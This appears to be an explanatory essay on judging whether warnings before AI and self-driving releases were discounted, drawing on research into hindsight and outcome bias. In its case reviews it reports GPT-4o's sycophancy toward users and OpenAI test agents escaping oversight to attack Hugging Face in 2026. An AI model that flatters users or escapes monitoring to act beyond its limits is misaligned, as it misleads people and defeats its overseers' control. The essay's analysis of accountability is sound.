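Two reports seem a reasonable trigger if the immediate result is only a two-day test. With five major updates a year, the company would run about two unnecessary tests a year, and fewer if the reports had to describe the same kind of fault. Testers should write their reports before discussing the product with each other, because one confident colleague could otherwise persuade several others to object or to stay silent. If there is a danger of serious injury, one report that others can reproduce should be enough.

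A rule for a chatbot could then read:

| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Trigger | If two testers separately report the same kind of worrying behaviour, or one can reproduce an answer that could seriously hurt someone, the release waits for a two-day test of that behaviour. If the test finds the fault or cannot settle the question, the release waits for a repair. Good results on other measures do not lift the hold. |
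| Decider | The head of user safety, or a named deputy, decides whether the trigger applies and whether the test has settled the matter. Neither reports to the product team or earns a bonus for meeting launch dates. |
| Record | Before the release, the decider files the testers' own words, the test results, the decision, the reasons and what would reverse it. Any exception needs the chief executive's signature, goes to the board the same day and expires after 14 days. |
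| Appeal | A tester or the product manager may appeal within one working day to the board's safety committee, which answers within two. The release waits for the answer. |

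## Judging afterwards whether a warning was discounted

If a company files each warning with its response and the reasons for it, an outsider can later check how the company made a release decision. Otherwise, a journalist, board member or court has to reconstruct the decision from messages, test results and interviews. These investigators also know that the product failed, which the managers did not know when they decided. This knowledge can cause hindsight bias, which makes the failure look more predictable than it was, and outcome bias, which makes a decision seem worse because it ended badly, even to someone who knows what the odds were at the time.

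### Why a failure looks predictable afterwards

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured hindsight bias in a 1975 paper that a medical journal later reprinted as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003). Students in Israel read about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the 1814 war between British and Gurkha forces, and estimated the probability of each of four possible outcomes. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a sentence with an ending for the event, which was false for three of the groups.

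In all 24 of Fischhoff's comparisons, people rated an outcome as more likely when they had read that it happened, by 10.8 percentage points on average. For example, students who read about a conflict between the British and the Gurkhas without learning how it ended gave the British a 34% chance of victory and the Gurkhas 21%. Students who read that the British had won put the British chance at 57%, and those who read that the Gurkhas had won put the Gurkha chance at 38%.

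The ending also changed which facts seemed important. Students who believed the British had won rated the passage's statement that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" 5.8 out of 7 for relevance, while those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.1. Fischhoff quotes Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian of the attack on Pearl Harbor: "After the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear." A tester's remark that a chatbot "feels off" could likewise seem crucial after a scandal about flattery and irrelevant after a data leak.

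Trying to ignore the ending helped very little. When Fischhoff asked 80 students to answer as if they did not know the ending, the average gap was still 9.2 points. In a third experiment, students guessed how others had answered without knowing the ending, which is close to an investigator's task. Students who knew the ending guessed 8.7 points higher than students who did not.

Witnesses have the same difficulty with their own memories. Fischhoff describes a study in which people predicted the results of President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union, then tried to recall their predictions up to six months later. When they believed an event had happened, they remembered giving it a higher probability than they had. Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) reports that some former employees were not surprised when OpenAI disclosed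 it had found a recording device in an executive conference room. They may have had good reason to expect trouble, since some staff had been warning about security for years, but only messages from before the discovery can show what they expected.

Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one success and two failures. The successful study, with 890 people, found an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. One of the failures, *Hindsight Bias* (Seda and colleagues, 2025), tested 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference in its main comparison. When the researchers pooled all the data, the effect was only 0.12. An investigator should expect some hindsight bias, but cannot correct for it by subtracting ten points from every estimate.

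### Why a bad result makes a decision look bad

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, told people the odds so that a bad result could not make them think the risk had been higher. In their first experiment, 20 American students rated the thinking behind 15 medical decisions on a scale from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). In one case, a physician chose a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but that killed 8% of patients. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the man survived and −0.05 when he died. Across all seven matched pairs of cases, success raised the rating by 0.70. Seven of the eight students the researchers asked said the outcome should not count, but their ratings showed the same bias.

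Another experiment used bets to rule out any suspicion that the decision-maker had missed a medical clue. A man turned down a guaranteed $200 for an 80% chance of $300, and a fair roulette wheel decided the result. On a scale from 30 to −30, participants rated his choice at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost.

The evidence is somewhat firmer for outcome bias than for hindsight bias. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the medical experiment with 692 people and found effects of 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations. The effect was 0.64 even among participants who said outcomes should not matter.

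However, Baron and Hershey accept that a bad outcome can be evidence of a poor decision when the judge does not know what the decision-maker knew, especially if the decision-maker has a motive to hide it. A journalist who has only a company's press release can fairly suspect a poor decision after a serious failure. Once the journalist has the test results and messages, those should count for much more than the outcome.

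An inquiry can reduce both biases by having some people read the evidence without knowing what happened. Staff could remove the names and dates from testers' notes on ten releases, one of which failed, and ask readers which notes worry them most. If they choose the notes on the failed release, the warning was probably clear at the time, although luck alone would produce that result one time in ten. Adding more releases makes a lucky choice less likely, but adding more readers does not remove the luck, because they all see the same notes.

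### Why a search after a failure nearly always finds a warning

Inquiries seldom examine decisions that turn out well, as Baron and Hershey remark, so they miss the similar warnings that came before successful releases.

The more worries investigators search through, the more likely they are to find one that matches the failure by chance. Suppose staff record 60 worries about a release, spread at random over 20 kinds of fault. Even if none of the staff has any insight into the product's weaknesses, there is a 95% chance that at least one worry concerns the fault that later occurs (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). With ten worries, the chance is 40%. In a large company whose employees write thousands of messages about every product, investigators will nearly always find someone who appears to have known about the fault.

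An investigator can run the same search on releases that went well, using the same words, channels and number of weeks before launch. If a similar warning turns up before half of them, its presence before the failure means much less. The comparison needs a fair number of releases. If five successful releases yield no similar warning, the true rate among such releases could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. With 20, the limit falls to 14%.

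### Six questions about a warning

An investigator can work through these questions in order:

1. **Did the warning exist before the decision?** A message with a reliable date is much better evidence than an interview after the failure.
2. **Did it reach someone who could act?** The investigator should identify who could have refused the release, and check whether that person read the warning or only appeared on a mailing list.
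3. **How specific was it?** The original wording matters more than what the sender now says it meant. A useful check is whether a colleague could have designed a test from it.
4. **Did it concern the fault that occurred?** It helps to write the fault in the warning beside the fault that caused the harm, because a general word such as "unsafe" can cover both.
5. **How often did people raise similar warnings before releases that went well?** This shows how much attention the warning deserved at the time.
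6. **What did the company do in response?** It may have run a test, restricted the product, refused with reasons or done nothing.

If the answer to the first question is no, there was no warning to discount. If there was a warning but it never reached anyone who could act on it, the inquiry should look mainly at the people who designed the complaints channel. The answers to the fourth and fifth questions determine how much blame a manager deserves for going ahead after reading a warning.

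The table applies the questions to one warning from each case. **D** means the answer is documented in a published record, in papers reporters have seen, or in a statement by the company or a named participant. **U** means the answer rests on unnamed sources, and **?** means it is not publicly known.

| Warning | 1. Before the decision? | 2. Reached someone who could act? | 3. Specific? | 4. Same fault? | 5. Similar warnings before good releases? | 6. Response? |
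|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sydney:** Gupta's forum complaint, 2022 | D: yes | D: one support employee replied. ?: anyone who could stop the launch | D: yes, with the chatbot's replies | D: yes | ? | ?: no specific change is public |
| **GPT-4o:** testers' doubts about HH, 2025 | D: yes | D: managers knew it felt "off". ?: whether they heard the word "sycophancy" | D: vague. U: named sycophancy | D: broadly, the model's manner. U: exactly | ? | D: released after good test results |
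| **Cruise:** staff records on children and pits, 2023 | D: yes | ? | D: yes | D: no, for the dragging | ? | D: restrictions and repairs, by Cruise's account |
| **Uber:** Miller's email, 2018 | D: yes, by five days | D: yes | D: yes, but with several problems at once | D: yes, the supervision of backup drivers | ? | ? |
| **Bard:** reviewers' risk evaluation, 2023 | D: yes | D: the head of the review group. ?: whether senior leaders saw its conclusion | U: not ready, could cause harm | No serious injury on record | ? | D: a limited launch with disclaimers, by Gennai's account |
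| **OpenAI:** two employees' emails, 2026 | D: yes, by months | D: yes, top executives | D: poor monitoring of model tests | D: in part | ? | D: tests had to keep to schedule. U: no safeguards added |

### Where the answers pull apart

The fifth column is empty for all six cases. Outsiders can show that these warnings existed but can't tell how unusual any of them was. Miller may have sent the only email of its kind that year, or Uber's executives may have received one every month, and the crash would have made his famous either way.

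Sydney has the closest match between the warning and the later fault, but the weakest evidence that the warning reached anyone with power. Uber's case is almost the reverse. The right executives had Miller's email but little time to act on it, and without their replies, an investigator cannot tell whether they ignored his complaints or had begun to look into them.

Cruise received early, specific warnings and responded to them, but they concerned a different fault from the one that caused the dragging. An investigator who gave one point for each favourable answer would rate the case as strong, but favourable answers to the other questions cannot make up for a "no" to the fourth. The staff records do support a complaint about how Cruise accepted danger to children and road workers, and would do so even if nobody had been dragged.

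For GPT-4o, the answers to the second, third and fourth questions rely on unnamed employees' accounts of the same Slack channel. All three are stronger if posts there named sycophancy and managers read them, and weaker if the employees misremember the posts. An investigator should therefore count them as one uncertain piece of evidence rather than three.

Bard is the only case in the table without a serious failure, so outcome bias may favour Google. If a diver had died after following the chatbot's advice, the decision to launch with disclaimers would look reckless to many people, even though the leaders would have known the same things when they made it. The lack of a known injury does not prove the reviewers wrong, since the limits on the launch may have prevented one.

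The OpenAI emails reached senior people, but perhaps not those making the relevant decisions. According to *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the New York Times investigation, employees said that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its security chief, Dane Stuckey, made many of the everyday security decisions, while Sam Altman was not deeply involved. Another executive who received a warning would still have had to persuade someone else.

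News reports can also make a company's responsibility sound clearer than it is. OpenAI wrote that some early signals before the Hugging Face attack "could have triggered an earlier response". According to the summary of International Business Times' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked Hugging Face In July* (2026), the company acknowledged that some early signs "should have triggered a faster response". If both refer to the same statement, changing "could" to "should" turned a remark about what was possible into an admission of fault. Anyone judging the case should check the original wording.

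### Records that would settle the open entries

Most of the gaps in the table would close if investigators could see a few ordinary business records:

| Case | Record to look for | What it would settle |
|---|---|---|
| Sydney | The forum's internal referrals, the log of Gupta's conversation and the safety board's files | Who saw the complaint and which model it concerned |
| GPT-4o | The Slack posts, the channel's membership and the minutes of the release meeting | Whether managers knew that testers had named sycophancy |
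| Cruise | The hazard register, with the names of those who approved each entry | Who accepted the danger and on what terms |
| Uber | Replies and new instructions between 13 and 18 March 2018 | Whether anyone had begun to act |
| Bard | The reviewers' draft and the version that went to senior leaders | Whether the words "not ready" survived |
| OpenAI, 2026 | The full email exchange and the on-call staff's notes on the June alert | What executives knew, and why staff let the test continue |

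Minutes often record only the decision, so testers' notes may be more useful. Investigators should get the original notes, with their editing history, because a summary written after the failure will probably leave out the doubts and false leads. They should ask the company to preserve all these records before interviews begin.

An investigator couldn't answer the fifth question from any of these records. That would take a log of every warning about every release, including warnings about problems that never occurred. Few outsiders will get such a log, and the company may not have kept one. A workable substitute is to choose ten or twenty earlier releases at random and collect the testers' notes for each. For GPT-4o, that would mean including smaller updates or other models, which would make the comparison less exact.

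Interviews can fill some of the remaining gaps. The Colorado Division of Probation Services' *Trust the process not the product* (2019), a guide based on Baron and Hershey's work, advises supervisors to consider what people knew at the time before commenting on their decisions. It also suggests asking how someone would decide in different circumstances, to find out whether they follow a rule only because it has worked before. An investigator could ask a manager what warning from a tester would have stopped the launch. If the manager cannot think of one, the wording of the actual warning probably made little difference.

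### What the cases against OpenAI may reveal

Lawsuits can force a company to hand over records that no journalist could obtain. The suits over ChatGPT may produce the Slack posts about HH. If the states try to prove that OpenAI set out to manipulate users, the suits may also produce records of why it favoured HH and kept the version before it. OpenAI replied to the states that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system could be perfect, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

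The number of suits is a poor guide to the strength of the evidence. Bernard and Hendrix point out that the eight states filed separately but share the same lawyers, and that their complaints contain large identical passages. For an investigator, the complaints are closer to one accusation than eight. Texas has also sued OpenAI and Altman over harmful advice and the chatbot's appeal to children, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*.

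Some of the state actions may also produce records about OpenAI's tests of its newest models. The headline of Associated Press' *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) indicates that the October suits go beyond chatbots. California's case concerns the Hugging Face attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of AI agents took part in the attack over about two and a half days, and that it was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI was testing dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

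Fischhoff's experiments give reason to check a judgement like "entirely foreseeable". California could support it with forecasts, emails or risk assessments from before July, possibly including the two employees' messages. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped. The state does not have to decide which at this stage, but an inquiry does, because staff who ignored a sign understood it and carried on, while staff who missed one needed better monitoring or training. According to the complaint, OpenAI's position is that it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, which would mean that staff missed the signs.

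Court records will still be lopsided. The plaintiffs' lawyers will look for warnings that support their claims and have no reason to collect warnings that came before successful releases. OpenAI does have a reason, because a long list of false alarms would help explain why its managers discounted the true ones. But the list would also show the plaintiffs every other danger that staff had reported, so the company may prefer not to produce it. A judge or an independent expert could ask for a random sample of releases, so that neither side chooses which ones are examined.

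The cases may also end before much becomes public. Meta settled similar claims by state attorneys general in August 2026, and *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* describes the new suits as following the same approach. If OpenAI settles too, how many of its internal documents the public sees will depend on the terms. A settlement would not prove that managers had discounted a warning, since companies settle for many reasons, including the cost of a trial.

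### Telling a poor decision from bad luck

In Baron and Hershey's example, about eight of every 100 suitable patients die from a heart operation. Nobody can tell beforehand which patients will die, so if operating was right for the 92 who survived, it was also right for the eight who died. A decision to release a product can likewise be reasonable and still turn out badly. It is reasonable if the people making it have good reason to think, from what they know or could easily find out, that releasing the product is better than waiting.

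The words "could easily have found out" matter because without them a manager could avoid blame by never asking questions. A manager who hears that a model feels off and releases it the same afternoon cannot use ignorance of what the tester meant as an excuse if a short conversation would have cleared it up. But it would be unfair to expect the manager to run a six-month study because of one vague remark.

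Before criticising a decision, an investigator can ask whether the criticism would still hold if the release had gone well. Sending out test cars with one poorly supervised driver in each would have been a bad idea even if nobody had stepped into the road. Launching a chatbot that might give a few odd answers is often acceptable, even if one answer turns out to be unusually embarrassing.

The same test can show that a decision was poor even though it turned out well. Cruise's executives kept the cars running after the October crash, and no similar collision followed. The chance of one was at most about 10%, so that was the likely result even if the decision was wrong. An inquiry should ask what the executives knew on 3 October about the fault and whether they could have paused the fleet until engineers understood it.

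A court may also have to decide whether a company should pay for the harm, which need not depend on whether its managers decided badly. Baron and Hershey note that it can make sense to punish people more severely for worse consequences, because it is usually hard to learn what they knew. A manufacturer may also have to pay for a defective product even if it took reasonable care. A verdict against OpenAI could therefore mean that ChatGPT was defective, that the company misled its users or that it failed to act on a warning, and readers will need to check which of these the court found.
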